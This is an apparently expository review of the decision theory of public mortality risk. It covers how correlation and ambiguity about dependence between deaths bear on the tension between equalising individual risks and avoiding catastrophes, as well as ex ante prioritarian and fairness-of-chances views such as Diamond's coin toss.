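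In a larger group, the missing information can be enormous. Suppose that among a hundred people there is a 99 per cent chance that exactly one person, chosen at random, dies, a 0.99 per cent chance that nobody dies, and a 0.01 per cent chance that everyone does. Each person's risk is 1 per cent. The chance that any two given people both die is 1 in 10,000, and the variance of the number of deaths is 0.99, both exactly as if the risks were independent. But if the risks were independent, the chance that everyone dies would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰ rather than 1 in 10,000.

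Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, study how likely a large total can be when every pair of risks is independent. Pairwise independence fixes the variance of the total but sets only an upper limit on the chance that the total is large. For a hundred people who each face a 1 per cent risk of death, their exact limit on the chance of ten or more deaths is 1.1 per cent, compared with a chance of less than one in ten million under full independence. A regulator who has estimated every pairwise correlation correctly could still be badly wrong about the risk of a large accident.

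With more than two people, the critical correlation still determines whether a transfer between Ann and Bob makes the distribution more catastrophic, if the transfer changes only the chances that Ann alone dies, that Bob alone dies, or that just the two of them die. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

A weaker assumption is that the transfer leaves the variance of everyone else's total unchanged. The comparison then covers only the variance, and it needs an extra term for the covariance between Ann's and Bob's deaths and other people's. Moving risk from someone who would die alone to someone who would die with many others can raise the variance even if the correlation between those two people's deaths stays the same.

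If a policy also changes the dependence among the other people's deaths, we can infer almost nothing from the transfer alone about how the variance of the total death toll changes. The transfer can change the variance of Ann's and Bob's combined toll by no more than 2. The variance of the toll among 98 other people with risks of 1 per cent can be anywhere from about 0.02 to 95, depending on how their deaths are correlated.

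### Can risk move from one person to another?

The analysis so far assumes that a planner can move risk between people. In *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks*, Cox (2012) objected to borrowing from the study of income in this way. He mainly criticized the use of the Atkinson index, a measure of income inequality that researchers had begun to apply to deaths from air pollution. He judged these applications logically incoherent and not necessarily ethically desirable. Bernard and colleagues also attribute to him the objection that risk, unlike money, can't be transferred between people.

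Other papers support their reply that the comparison is between policies. Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013), in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, point out that health policy redistributes risk across a population even though nobody literally transfers it. Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022), in *When the technical is also normative*, observe that selective investment can shift health between groups over time. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, accept some criticisms of existing applications but don't think they justify abandoning the approach.

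The reply succeeds for Keeney's problem. The definition of an equalising transfer also avoids a difficulty that Harper and colleagues raise about ratio-based measures. If Ann's risk of death is 2 per cent and Bob's is 1 per cent, her risk is twice his, but their chances of survival, 98 and 99 per cent, are nearly the same. Moving half a percentage point of risk from Ann to Bob equalises both their risks of death and their chances of survival. Cox's demand that comparisons of risk take account of time is harder to meet. Two people with equal risks this year may have lived with very unequal ones for decades, and a single-period model leaves that out.

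The reply also affects Keeney's conflict. If we are comparing policies, we have no reason to assume that they differ only in individual risks. A flood wall, a vaccination campaign or a new factory site changes both people's risks and how those risks depend on each other. A transfer that leaves everyone's risks independent is only one possibility.

### How often can a policy lower the correlation?

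Bernard and colleagues conclude that a policy can reduce inequality and catastrophe together "in specific situations", but that in general there is a trade-off. They base this on mathematics, not on a count of actual policies. Whether the two goals conflict probably depends a great deal on the kind of hazard.

Drawing lots is the most direct method. In an example from Blanchet and colleagues, an earthquake threatens three buildings, and the planner has enough resources to protect two of them completely, which would leave the third certain to collapse. Spreading the resources evenly gives each building a one-third chance of collapse but makes the number of collapses uncertain. If the planner instead draws lots for the two full protections, each building still has a one-third chance of collapse, and exactly one collapses.

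The same method works for anything that comes in whole units, such as places in a lifeboat or courses of a scarce drug. Statisticians call it sampling without replacement, and Lauzier, Lin and Wang mention it as a natural source of negative dependence.

Drawing lots changes who is exposed but not how many people are exposed at once. If an earthquake would destroy a hundred unprotected houses, choosing those houses by lot equalizes the risks, but a hundred houses are still destroyed together. The equality also lasts only until the draw, after which some people know they have no protection. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, call an arrangement in which one member of a group bears the whole loss a "scapegoat allocation", with the designated driver as an everyday example. When a loss is divisible,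 risk-averse people do better by each taking a share. A death can't be divided, so if exactly one person will die, that person has to bear the whole loss.

Only a few hazards by themselves make deaths mutually exclusive. In the example of Gajdos and colleagues, the hurricane can destroy only one of the two cities, so deaths in one rule out deaths in the other.

Splitting up a shared danger is likely to be possible more often. Suppose forty people work at one site. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an explosion that kills all of them, and a further 1 per cent chance of a smaller one that kills only the twenty who work closest. Twenty people then have a risk of 2 per cent and twenty have a risk of 1 per cent. Now suppose the company moves the work to two distant sites with twenty people each, and each site has an independent 1.5 per cent chance a year of an explosion that kills everyone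 there. The expected number of deaths is still 0.6 a year and everyone now has the same risk, but the chance of losing all forty falls from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. The policy works because the original risks were highly correlated, as they often are in industrial accidents, and it doesn't depend on one person's death protecting anyone else.

Other ways of making risks more equal raise the correlation between deaths. If everyone is given the same protection, a single flaw can defeat it for everyone at once, as with the car navigation system that Bernard and colleagues imagine. Whether a policy avoids Keeney's conflict therefore depends on the hazard and the remedy, and a planner needs to know how deaths would be correlated under each option. This may be hard to find out. In the cases that Blanchet and colleagues describe, the correlation comes from soil and building layout for earthquakes,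 from the way water moves between regions for floods, and from unknown patterns of transmission and travel for pandemics.

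## What if nobody knows how the risks are correlated?

If nobody knows how the risks are correlated, equalising them widens the range of death tolls the planner must consider possible. Blanchet and colleagues prove this for a planner who knows each person's risk but not how the risks depend on each other, whereas Bernard and colleagues treat the correlation as known. A planner may lack this information because, as Liu and Liu (2026) point out in *Portfolio Diversification and Concentration under Dependence Uncertainty*, data on related risks sometimes come from separate sources, so they don't show how the risks move together.

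Economists call a choice ambiguous if the decision maker doesn't know the probabilities of the outcomes. Here the planner knows Ann's and Bob's risks, and therefore the expected number of deaths, but usually not the probability of any particular death toll.

### The set of possible distributions

For individual risks p₁, …, p_N, let D(p₁, …, p_N) be the set of all distributions of the number of deaths that are compatible with those risks. Each way the deaths could depend on one another gives one member of the set.

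With two people, the chance that both die determines the whole distribution. As the previous section explained, this chance can't exceed the smaller risk or fall below either zero or p₁ + p₂ − 1.

| Ann's and Bob's risks | Possible chances that both die |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 0 to 1/4 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |

If one named person is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each faces a risk of one half, the possibilities range from exactly one death for certain to an even chance that both die or neither does, with independent risks in between. The lowest possible probability that both die depends only on the expected number of deaths, which an equalising transfer of risk doesn't change. The highest is the smaller of the two risks, which the transfer raises. Equalising the risks therefore adds only possibilities in which the probability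 that both die is higher than was possible before.

In larger groups, equal individual risks are compatible with any distribution of the death toll whose mean equals the sum of those risks. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) relies on this fact. If we draw a death toll from any such distribution and then choose the victims by lot, everyone has the same risk and the toll keeps its distribution. If a hundred people each have a 1 per cent risk, the planner can't rule out a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths or a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

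### Why more equality means more ambiguity

The main theorem in Keeney's setting is that one allocation of risk is at least as equal as another if and only if its set of possible distributions contains the other's.

The first half of the proof uses random swaps. Suppose Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4, with any dependence between them. A separate random device sometimes swaps their outcomes, which never changes the number of deaths. If it swaps them a quarter of the time, their risks become 7/16 and 5/16, and if it does so half the time, both become 3/8. Every distribution of deaths that was possible under the original risks is therefore still possible under the more equal ones. In a larger group, the device shuffles everyone's outcomes, and a theorem by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff ensures that for every more equal allocation of risk, some random shuffle produces it. The shuffle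 is hypothetical and is used only to show that one of the unknown forms of dependence would give the same distribution of deaths.

This half was already known. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the shuffling argument for financial losses and gave risks with two outcomes, such as death and survival, as an example.

The converse uses the nested arrangement, in which a person with a lower risk dies only if everyone with a higher risk does. For any number j, nesting gives the highest possible expected number of deaths in excess of j, and this maximum equals the sum of all the individual risks except the j highest. If the set for allocation B contains the set for allocation A, then B's maximum is at least as high as A's for every j. Since both allocations have the same total risk, the j most exposed people in B can't bear more of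 it than the j most exposed people in A, which is one of the standard definitions of B being at least as equal as A.

The theorem ranks fewer pairs of allocations than a comparison under independence. In the earlier three-person example, independent risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 gave a more catastrophic distribution than independent risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the dependence between the risks is unknown, each allocation has a set of possible distributions of deaths, and neither set contains the other. All three people can die only under the first allocation, and an equal chance of two deaths or none is possible only under the second.

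### Weighing the worst case against the best

A larger set is not necessarily worse, because it still contains all the distributions in the smaller one. To evaluate a set, Blanchet and colleagues use a rule known as α-maxmin. The planner finds the average utility under the worst distribution in the set and under the best, and then calculates

value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case.

A planner with α = 1 looks only at the worst case, and one with α = 0 looks only at the best. The shape of the utility function over deaths determines which distribution is which. A concave function makes the nested arrangement the worst case, while a convex function makes it the best. At the other extreme is the arrangement that keeps the death toll as close as possible to its mean, whose distribution depends only on the expected number of deaths. Equalising the risks therefore has these effects:

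| Utility function over deaths | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Concave (catastrophe averse) | Gets worse or stays the same | Stays the same |
| Convex (catastrophe accepting) | Stays the same | Improves or stays the same |

From this, the paper derives a theorem about two preferences. One is risk equity, and the other is ambiguity avoidance, meaning that if one set contains another, the planner prefers the smaller. Risk equity holds if and only if α = 0 or the utility function is convex. Ambiguity avoidance holds if and only if α = 1 or the function is concave. A planner can have both preferences only in three degenerate cases:

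- The utility function is a straight line.
- The function is convex and the planner looks only at the worst case.
- The function is concave and the planner looks only at the best case.

In each of these cases the planner is indifferent between all allocations with the same expected number of deaths. The planner meets the definitions of both preferences only because those definitions include indifference.

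The same convention makes optimism look more favourable to equality than it is. Setting α = 0 guarantees risk equity for any utility function, but a planner with a concave function is then only indifferent between more and less equal risks. As the table shows, no choice of α makes such a planner strictly prefer more equal risks. Keeney's conflict therefore remains in this setting even without the assumption of independence.

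Two extreme cases show the role of the utility function. Suppose again that Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a village that can cope with losing one of them but not both. If their risks are 1/2 and 1/4, the chance of losing both is at most 1/4. If each has a risk of 3/8, it could be as high as 3/8. A cautious planner would therefore make one doctor as safe as possible instead of equalizing the risks. Now suppose the planner wants to avoid any death at all. The chance that someone dies is between 1/2 and 3/4 under the original risks and between 3/8 and 3/4 under the equal ones, so equalizing the risks adds only better possibilities.

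### An example with three people

Blanchet and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three people whose risks start at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and move in steps towards 0.5, while the expected number of deaths stays at 1.5. They use the concave function −d². For comparison, the table adds the convex function −√d and the values if the risks are independent.

| Function | Risks | Toll as close as possible to 1.5 | Independent | Nested |
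|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d² | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −2.5 | −2.68 | −2.9 |
| −d² | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| −√d | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | −1.21 | −1.18 | −1.14 |
| −√d | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.21 | −1.12 | −0.87 |

For the planner with −d², the best case is an even chance of one or two deaths, worth −2.5, whether or not the risks are equal. Equalizing the risks lowers the worst case from −2.9 to −4.5, because the chance that all three die together can rise from 0.1 to 0.5. This drop of 1.6 is five times the drop under independence. If the planner gives equal weight to the worst and best cases, the value falls from −2.7 to −3.5.

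The paper also considers a planner who looks at the worst case but subtracts a separate penalty for inequality. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared differences between each risk and the mean, the best risks in this example are 0.5 − 1/λ, 0.5 and 0.5 + 1/λ, as long as λ is at least 2. With λ = 10, they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. However large λ is, the planner never chooses full equality, because removing the last small differences barely reduces the penalty.

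That compromise depends on how the planner measures inequality. If the penalty is instead λ times the gap between the highest and lowest risks, the planner chooses full equality when λ is above 2 and the greatest possible inequality when it is below 2.

### Do people give more weight to the bad cases?

The conflict matters only if planners give weight to the bad cases, and there is some evidence that people do. *Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2017) reports an experiment on whether people react to not knowing how two random events are related. Participants faced two urns, each containing two balls that could be red or black. One ball would be drawn from each urn, and participants could bet on the colour of one of the drawn balls or on whether the two would have the same colour.

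Someone who prefers a bet on red to a bet on "same", and a bet on black to a bet on "different", can't be basing both choices on a single set of probabilities. The probabilities of red and black add up to one, and so do those of "same" and "different", so the single-urn bets can't both be more likely to win. The natural explanation is that the person dislikes not knowing how the urns are related, which matters only for bets that involve both urns. The experiment found evidence of this dislike, which only partly overlapped with ordinary aversion to an urn of unknown composition. But the prizes were about 25 dollars, so we can infer little from the result about how strongly people would react when lives are at stake.

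Berger and Bosetti's *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* found that policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris were generally averse to ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg*, by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), reports that choices were as consistent with expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known. Rival theories, including α-maxmin, had more room to explain behaviour when probabilities were unknown, but how well each theory fitted varied considerably from person to person, so no single value of α is likely to describe all planners.

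Instead of using the α-maxmin rule, a planner could handle ambiguity by assigning probabilities to the different forms of dependence. For instance, suppose Ann's and Bob's risks add up to less than one, and the planner thinks every possible chance of a joint death is equally likely. The average chance of a joint death is then half the smaller risk. Equalising their risks raises the smaller one, so it makes a joint death more likely on average. Other beliefs could reverse this, so we can't tell what such a planner would choose just from knowing that one set of possibilities contains another.

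### What if the planner knows something about the dependence?

The theorem assumes that every form of dependence is possible, which is in its own way as strong an assumption as independence. Chen and colleagues concede that assuming completely unknown dependence is sometimes unrealistic. An engineer may not know how explosions at two distant factories are correlated, but can usually rule out that one happens exactly when the other does.

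Partial knowledge of how the risks are correlated can greatly narrow the range of possible probabilities. Among a hundred people with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of ten or more deaths could be as high as 10 per cent if nothing is known about the dependence, but no more than 1.1 per cent if every pair of risks is independent. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) studies an intermediate case, in which the analyst knows the joint probabilities for some pairs and looks for the highest and lowest possible chance that the total exceeds a given number.

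Such knowledge can also make the theorem fail. Suppose Ann's risk is 1/2, Bob's is 1/4, and the planner knows only that their deaths are not negatively correlated. The chance that both die is then between 8/64 and 16/64. If the planner equalises the risks and still knows this, the range is 9/64 to 24/64. Equalising raises both limits on the chance of catastrophe, but neither range contains the other. The proof no longer works because it relies on randomly swapping two people's fates. When their risks are unequal and independent, the swap creates a negative correlation, which the planner has ruled out.

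The planner may also know more about one policy than about the other. In the earlier case where Ann dies whenever Bob does, both die with probability 16/64. If the planner is sure that equalising their risks also prevents any positive correlation, the chance that both die falls to at most 9/64, so equality is better even in the worst case. Blanchet and colleagues leave open which kinds of partial knowledge preserve their result.

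The theorem's reach also depends on the returns to spending. In Keeney's model the planner distributes chances of survival, but a real planner usually distributes money. The paper extends one direction of the theorem to other resources if each additional unit protects a person at least as well as the last, and it cites herd immunity from vaccination as an example. But many protective measures probably have diminishing returns. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 10 per cent risk, which half the budget would reduce to 3 per cent and the whole budget to 2 per cent. Dividing the money equally gives each a risk of 3 per cent, while spending it all on Ann gives risks of 2 and 10 per cent. The equal division results in half as many expected deaths as spending everything on Ann, and with the function −d² its worst case is −0.12, compared with −0.16.

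### Spreading money and spreading risk

Liu and Liu find a similar result for investors. If the dependence between assets is completely unknown, an investor can do no better than put everything into a single asset, according to many common measures of risk. One of these measures is expected shortfall, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of outcomes. In the worst case all assets fall together, so the risk of a mixed portfolio is the weighted average of the risks of its parts, and no mix is less risky than the least risky asset alone.

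The parallel with deaths is inexact because a loss of money can be divided. Suppose each of two bonds has a one-half chance of becoming worthless. An investor who buys only one has a one-half chance of losing everything. If the investor splits the money between them, that is still the worst case, but there are now better possibilities, such as a certain loss of exactly half. Equalising people's risks of death instead adds worse possibilities.

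Spreading the money can make the worst case strictly worse if it is measured by value at risk, the smallest loss that the investor will exceed with no more than a given probability. Suppose each bond has a 1 per cent chance of default and the given probability is 1.5 per cent. With all the money in one bond, the value at risk is zero. With half the money in each of two bonds, the chance of losing something could be 2 per cent, and the value at risk would then be half the investment.

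Information about how the risks depend on each other can restore the case for spreading them. In one of their examples, an investor chooses among three assets to minimise the expected loss plus half the standard deviation. If the assets are independent, the best portfolio has 33 per cent in the first and 67 per cent in the second. If the dependence is unknown and the investor plans for the worst case, the best portfolio has everything in the second. An investor can also consider only distributions close to a reference model, or rely on known means and covariances. Both approaches can favour a mixed portfolio, but neither guarantees one.

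A planner can sometimes reduce the ambiguity without learning more. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) considers a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better, and distinguishes equal treatment ex ante from equal treatment ex post. Randomised experiments, which society widely accepts, treat people equally only ex ante. Random assignment can also limit a disaster. Suppose a hundred people have been poisoned and one of two antidotes is useless, but nobody knows which. If everyone gets the same antidote, either nobody dies or all hundred do, and the planner can't say how likely each outcome is. If fifty people chosen by lot get each antidote, exactly fifty die, and everyone's risk is one half whichever antidote is useless.

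## Can a planner value equal risk without favouring shared deaths?

A planner can value equal risk without favouring shared deaths by caring about people's chances directly, instead of through a function of the number of deaths. Keeney's theorem then no longer applies, because it assumes that only the number of deaths counts. But the planner must either give up part of expected utility theory or treat the chances people once had as part of what happens to them.

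### Separate weights for deaths, chances and outcomes

Keeney took this approach himself five years after his theorem. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, he and Winkler proposed a utility model that covers the loss of life, the equity of people's chances of dying beforehand and the equity of the deaths afterwards. Sarin gave each of these three concerns a simple index, which makes it easier to see how they combine.

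For Ann and Bob, his index of equal chances is minus the gap between their risks. His index of equal outcomes is the chance that both live or both die. In a larger group, he ranks outcomes by the number of pairs in which one person lives and the other dies. Among four people, one death creates three such pairs, two deaths create four, and four deaths create none.

If the weights on deaths, equal outcomes and equal chances are a, b and c, his illustrative formula for two people is

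value = a × average of −(d/2)² + b × P(same fate) − c × |p₁ − p₂|.

| Prospect | Value |
|---|---|
| Named victim | −0.25a − c |
| Coin-toss victim | −0.25a |
| Independent risks | −0.375a + 0.5b |
| Shared fate | −0.5a + b |

The coin toss ranks above the named victim whenever c is positive, a ranking that no function of the number of deaths could produce. The other three tie if b is a quarter of a. The shared fate is the best of them if b is larger and the worst if b is smaller.

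If b is zero, the planner cares only about deaths and equal chances. Among prospects with the same individual risks, this planner always prefers the one with the smallest chance that both people die. The planner can still want to make independent risks more equal. An equalising transfer of δ narrows the gap between the risks by 2δ, which adds 2δc to the value. It also raises the chance that both die by δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ), which lowers the value by a/2 times that amount. The gap between two risks is never more than 1, so if c is at least a quarter of a, the transfer always raises the value overall.

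This planner therefore favours every equalising transfer between two independent risks, as Keeney required, but ranks the shared fate below both the coin toss and independent risks. Making independent risks more equal still makes a joint death more likely, but the planner accepts this as a drawback for the sake of equality and is not committed to welcoming it.

Sarin's formula ranks the coin toss above the certain death of either person. He warned against treating the term for equal chances as an ordinary utility and averaging it, because the coin toss would then rank no higher than either certain death.

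Sarin found a further problem in the usual way of measuring a utility function. To learn how bad risks of 0.6 and 0.4 are, an analyst would ask the planner what probability p makes them exactly as good as a gamble that gives equal risks of 0.5 with probability p and otherwise Ann's certain death. But the gamble gives Ann an overall risk of 0.6 only if p is 0.8. Any other answer leads to inconsistency, so every planner would have to answer 0.8, however strongly they felt about large inequalities. Sarin therefore used expected utility only for deaths and outcomes. He converted the result into an equivalent number of certain deaths and let the planner trade that number against equality of chances.

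An index of present chances also leaves out the past. *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk* (1989) calls equality of chances the more controversial kind of equity and proposes refining it to account for historical inequity. If Ann lived beside the previous hazardous plant, an equal share of the risk from the next one may not be fair to her.

### Which demands fit together?

Some of a planner's aims may be incompatible. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six possible demands for a society of two people. Each concerned how a fixed expected number of deaths should be divided among the four possible results: neither person dies, only Ann dies, only Bob dies, or both die. He looked for the largest sets of demands that a single ranking could satisfy, then did the same for rankings based on expected utility, which are more restricted.

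Some of the clashes are obvious, because nobody can prefer the shared fate to the coin toss and also prefer the coin toss to the shared fate. Others arise only under expected utility, such as the clash over preferring the coin toss to the certain death of either person.

Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, considered larger groups and compared probability distributions over the sets of people who might die. Gajdos and colleagues restate the paper's main theorem, which shows when a planner needs to know only each person's risk and the probability of each number of deaths. The theorem relies on swaps in who dies with whom. Suppose that Ann dies alone in some states of the world, and Bob dies with Carol and Dan in others. A swap moves a little probability so that Bob sometimes dies alone instead, and Ann sometimes dies with Carol and Dan. This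 changes neither anyone's risk nor the probability of any death toll.

If a planner has a complete and continuous ranking, the two lists are enough exactly when the planner is indifferent to all such swaps. For a hundred people, the two lists contain 199 independent numbers, while a full account of who might die with whom needs about 10³⁰. Sarin's formula uses only the two lists, so his approach assumes that the planner is indifferent to these swaps.

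### Who dies with whom

A planner might not be indifferent to the swaps for at least two reasons. One is that people belong to groups. In *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, Fishburn and Sarin studied how deaths fall across groups, such as families or neighbourhoods. They distinguished this "dispersive equity" from equality of individual risks, of group risks and of social outcomes, and from the harm done by a large death toll.

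Suppose four people live in two households of two, and two of them will die. A coin toss could pick both members of one household or one member of each. Either way, each person's risk of death is one half, and the expected number of deaths in each household is one. A planner who wants to disperse the deaths would still prefer one in each household.

The difficulty is deciding which groups matter. Four people can be divided into pairs in three ways, and any two victims belong to the same pair in one of them. Deaths spread across households may be concentrated in one workplace or age group.

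The other reason, from Gajdos and colleagues, is that people may care whether they die alone. In one of their examples, a skipper must decide which of five passengers will swim and which will board an overloaded lifeboat. In the table, the passengers are named Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve.

| Who dies | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann alone | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bob alone | 0 | 1/8 |
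| Carol alone | 0 | 1/8 |
| Ann, Dan and Eve | 0 | 1/4 |
| Bob, Dan and Eve | 1/8 | 0 |
| Carol, Dan and Eve | 1/8 | 0 |

Under both options, Ann, Dan and Eve each have a risk of 1/4, and Bob and Carol each have a risk of 1/8. The chance of one death is also the same under both options, as is the chance of three deaths. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that the first option is better because only one passenger risks dying alone, compared with two under the second.

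A planner who values equality has reason to disagree. Suppose dying with two others is half as bad as dying alone. Then under the second option, all five passengers have the same expected burden, equivalent to a 1/8 risk of dying alone. Under the first, Ann is the only passenger who risks dying alone, and her burden is 1/4, while Bob's and Carol's are only 1/16 each.

The formal proposal doesn't depend on that judgement. It requires the planner to be indifferent only to swaps between groups of the same size that die together. The ranking may then depend on each person's chance of dying alone, with one other person, with two others and so on, which takes 9,901 numbers for a population of 100. Gajdos and colleagues think it reasonable to prefer dying with others to dying alone, provided the number of others isn't large. A planner who agrees would favour some shared deaths out of concern for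 the people dying, not because equal risk requires it.

### Ex ante prioritarianism

A simpler way to value equal chances starts from each person's expected well-being. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Ex ante prioritarians apply this to people's prospects before the risk is resolved. As Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, write it, the value of a policy is

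g(U₁) + g(U₂) + … + g(U_N),

where U₁ is the first person's expected well-being and g is an increasing, strictly concave function. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, expected well-being is simply the chance of survival. With the square root as g, the four prospects have these values:

| Prospect | Chances of survival | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Coin-toss victim | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.41 |
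| Independent risks | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Shared fate | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.41 |

The order is the same for any strictly concave g, as Rheinberger and Treich show for three of the four prospects. The named victim comes last because raising one person's chance of survival from zero to one half adds more value than lowering another's from one to one half removes. For the same reason, the planner favours every equalising transfer between people who are otherwise alike. The other three prospects tie because the formula contains no term for correlation. The planner therefore values equal risk and, as long as individual risks stay the same, is catastrophe neutral.

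Because this planner is neutral about catastrophe, they will equalise independent risks even when that makes the death toll more catastrophic. Adler and colleagues suggest that when risks are independent, equalising transfers always lead from a less catastrophic option to a more catastrophic one, so an ex ante prioritarian will prefer the more catastrophic option. This claim is too strong if "more catastrophic" means a wider spread in the number of deaths. In the earlier three-person example, independent risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 were more catastrophic than risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but no series of equalising transfers led from one set to the other. A planner who uses the square root of each person's chance of survival does prefer the more catastrophic set. With a more sharply concave function, such as minus one over the square of the chance of survival, the planner prefers the less catastrophic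 set.

The approach also equalises well-being, which does not always equalise risk. Adler and colleagues prove that the planner favours transfers that equalise risk between people with the same wealth, but only in special cases between people with different wealth. Suppose Ann is rich and surviving is worth 4 to her and 1 to Bob, while death is worth 0 to both. Her chance of survival is 90 per cent and his is 80. If g is the square root, the planner would move a little risk from Ann to Bob, although he is already more exposed. If g is the logarithm, the value of survival does not affect the comparison, and the planner would move risk from Bob to Ann.

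A planner who does have a view about shared deaths can include it in the evaluation. Adler and colleagues mention hybrid rules that take a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post evaluation.

### Diamond's coin toss and the independence axiom

The standard objection to valuing chances in this way goes back to Diamond's (1967) *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a reply to the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued that a planner should maximise the sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's planner has no reason to toss a coin between two equally deserving people. Diamond thought this refuted Harsanyi, but one can also take it as an argument against the coin toss.

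That argument uses the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Like the sure-thing property, this axiom requires that replacing one part of a lottery with something equally good does not change the lottery's value. If Ann's death and Bob's are equally bad, the coin toss must be as good as the certain death of either one, but an ex ante prioritarian ranks the coin toss higher.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the preference for a coin toss as rationally permissible but not required. A planner may not mind which of two people receives a good but still care how the chances of receiving it are distributed. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that this preference arises because chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. This is the assumption that g is concave,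 interpreted as a claim about what chances are worth to people.

This view has an odd consequence, which Bradley and Stefánsson accept. A planner who wants to use a coin fairly should avoid learning how it landed before deciding which side stands for Ann. Once the planner knows it landed heads, deciding that heads means Ann dies is the same as choosing her to die. Critics see this aversion to information as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that it follows directly from caring about chances, so the criticism assumes what it is supposed to prove.

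### Should the planner toss again?

Suppose the coin has landed and Ann is to die. Her chance of survival is now zero and Bob's is one, as in the prospect with a named victim. A planner who looks only at present chances should prefer to toss again, and again after the second toss.

Tossing again can make both people worse off if it delays the rescue. Suppose the delay leaves each person with a 45 per cent chance of survival. With the square root as g, keeping to the first result has a value of 1 and tossing again has a value of 1.34, whichever way the coin fell. The planner therefore tosses again, and each person's overall chance of survival is 45 per cent instead of 50. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that the view prescribes sequences of choices that worsen everyone's expectations. This is awkward for its supporters, since a standard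 complaint against the rival ex post view is that it can prescribe a single choice with the same effect.

*Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) describes the dilemma as a choice between two principles. Dynamic consistency requires people to carry out the plan they thought best at the start. Consequentialism, as decision theorists use the term, requires them to consider only what can still happen when they decide. A planner who values fair chances has to give up one of the two.

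Trautmann and Wakker show that a planner can coherently avoid this problem by giving up consequentialism. They draw on the economist Mark Machina's example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide between two children. The child who loses has no claim to another toss, because having had a chance still counts after the toss. A planner who reasons like this sticks to the first result and never pays for the second toss. Where people can't be trusted to stick to the first result, organisations can commit them to it in advance.

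Bradley and Stefánsson add that a second toss would itself be unfair. If heads means that Ann dies, and the planner tosses again only after heads, her overall risk falls to 1/4 and Bob's rises to 3/4. This is a good objection to a planner who is tempted to rescue Ann in particular. It doesn't apply to a planner who would toss again after either result, since the overall risks then stay equal. That policy is flawed because the second toss achieves nothing that the first had not.

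In a medical version of their harder case, Ann, Bob and Carol will all die without a drug, and there is only one dose. It would certainly save Carol but works slightly less well for Ann and Bob. The planner can give it to Carol or toss a coin between the other two. Before the toss, the planner may prefer tossing because it makes the chances more equal. After the toss, only one person will get the dose in any case, so the planner would rather give it to Carol, who would benefit most. A planner who foresees this change of mind might conclude that there is no point in tossing.

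Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the toss gave Ann and Bob something of value, which the planner would destroy by going back on the result. A planner who values chances therefore has a reason to stick to the plan even after the coin has landed.

The planner in this case may also give up expected survivors to equalise chances, and how many depends on how concave g is. If g is the square root, the planner prefers the toss as long as the drug gives the winner more than a 50 per cent chance of survival, and so would give up almost half the expected survivors. If g is the 0.9th power, which is much closer to a straight line, the winner's chance would have to be above about 93 per cent. The axioms don't determine how concave g should be, so anyone who values equal chances has to decide.

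Trautmann and Wakker expected many people to judge by chances before a lottery and by outcomes after it, but in 2010 they knew of no study that had tested this directly. A later laboratory experiment, *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, found that this was the most common pattern. It also examined whether participants wanted to commit in advance and how they planned for each contingency. The results strongly supported the explanation that participants were consistent over time but did not judge by consequences alone. If so, people would not want to prevent their own switch from chances to outcomes, and a planner who refuses to reconsider after the toss may be sticking to the original decision more firmly than the public would like.

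### Can a fair chance be part of the outcome?

One reply to Broome's objection is that a planner who maximises von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility can account for fairness by describing the outcomes fully enough. "Ann dies after a fair toss" and "Ann dies because the planner picked her" are different outcomes, and the second may be worse. Suppose the first has a utility of −1 and the second −1 − k, where k is the badness of having had no fair chance. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of −1, and picking Ann has one of −1 − k. The planner prefers the toss without violating the independence axiom, because the two outcomes are not equally good.

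Keeney and Winkler's model similarly includes equality of chances in a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which they presented as an appropriate use of such functions. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe outcomes more fully or to give up the principle that Diamond's example violates. They note that describing outcomes more fully satisfies consequentialism in form, though perhaps not in substance.

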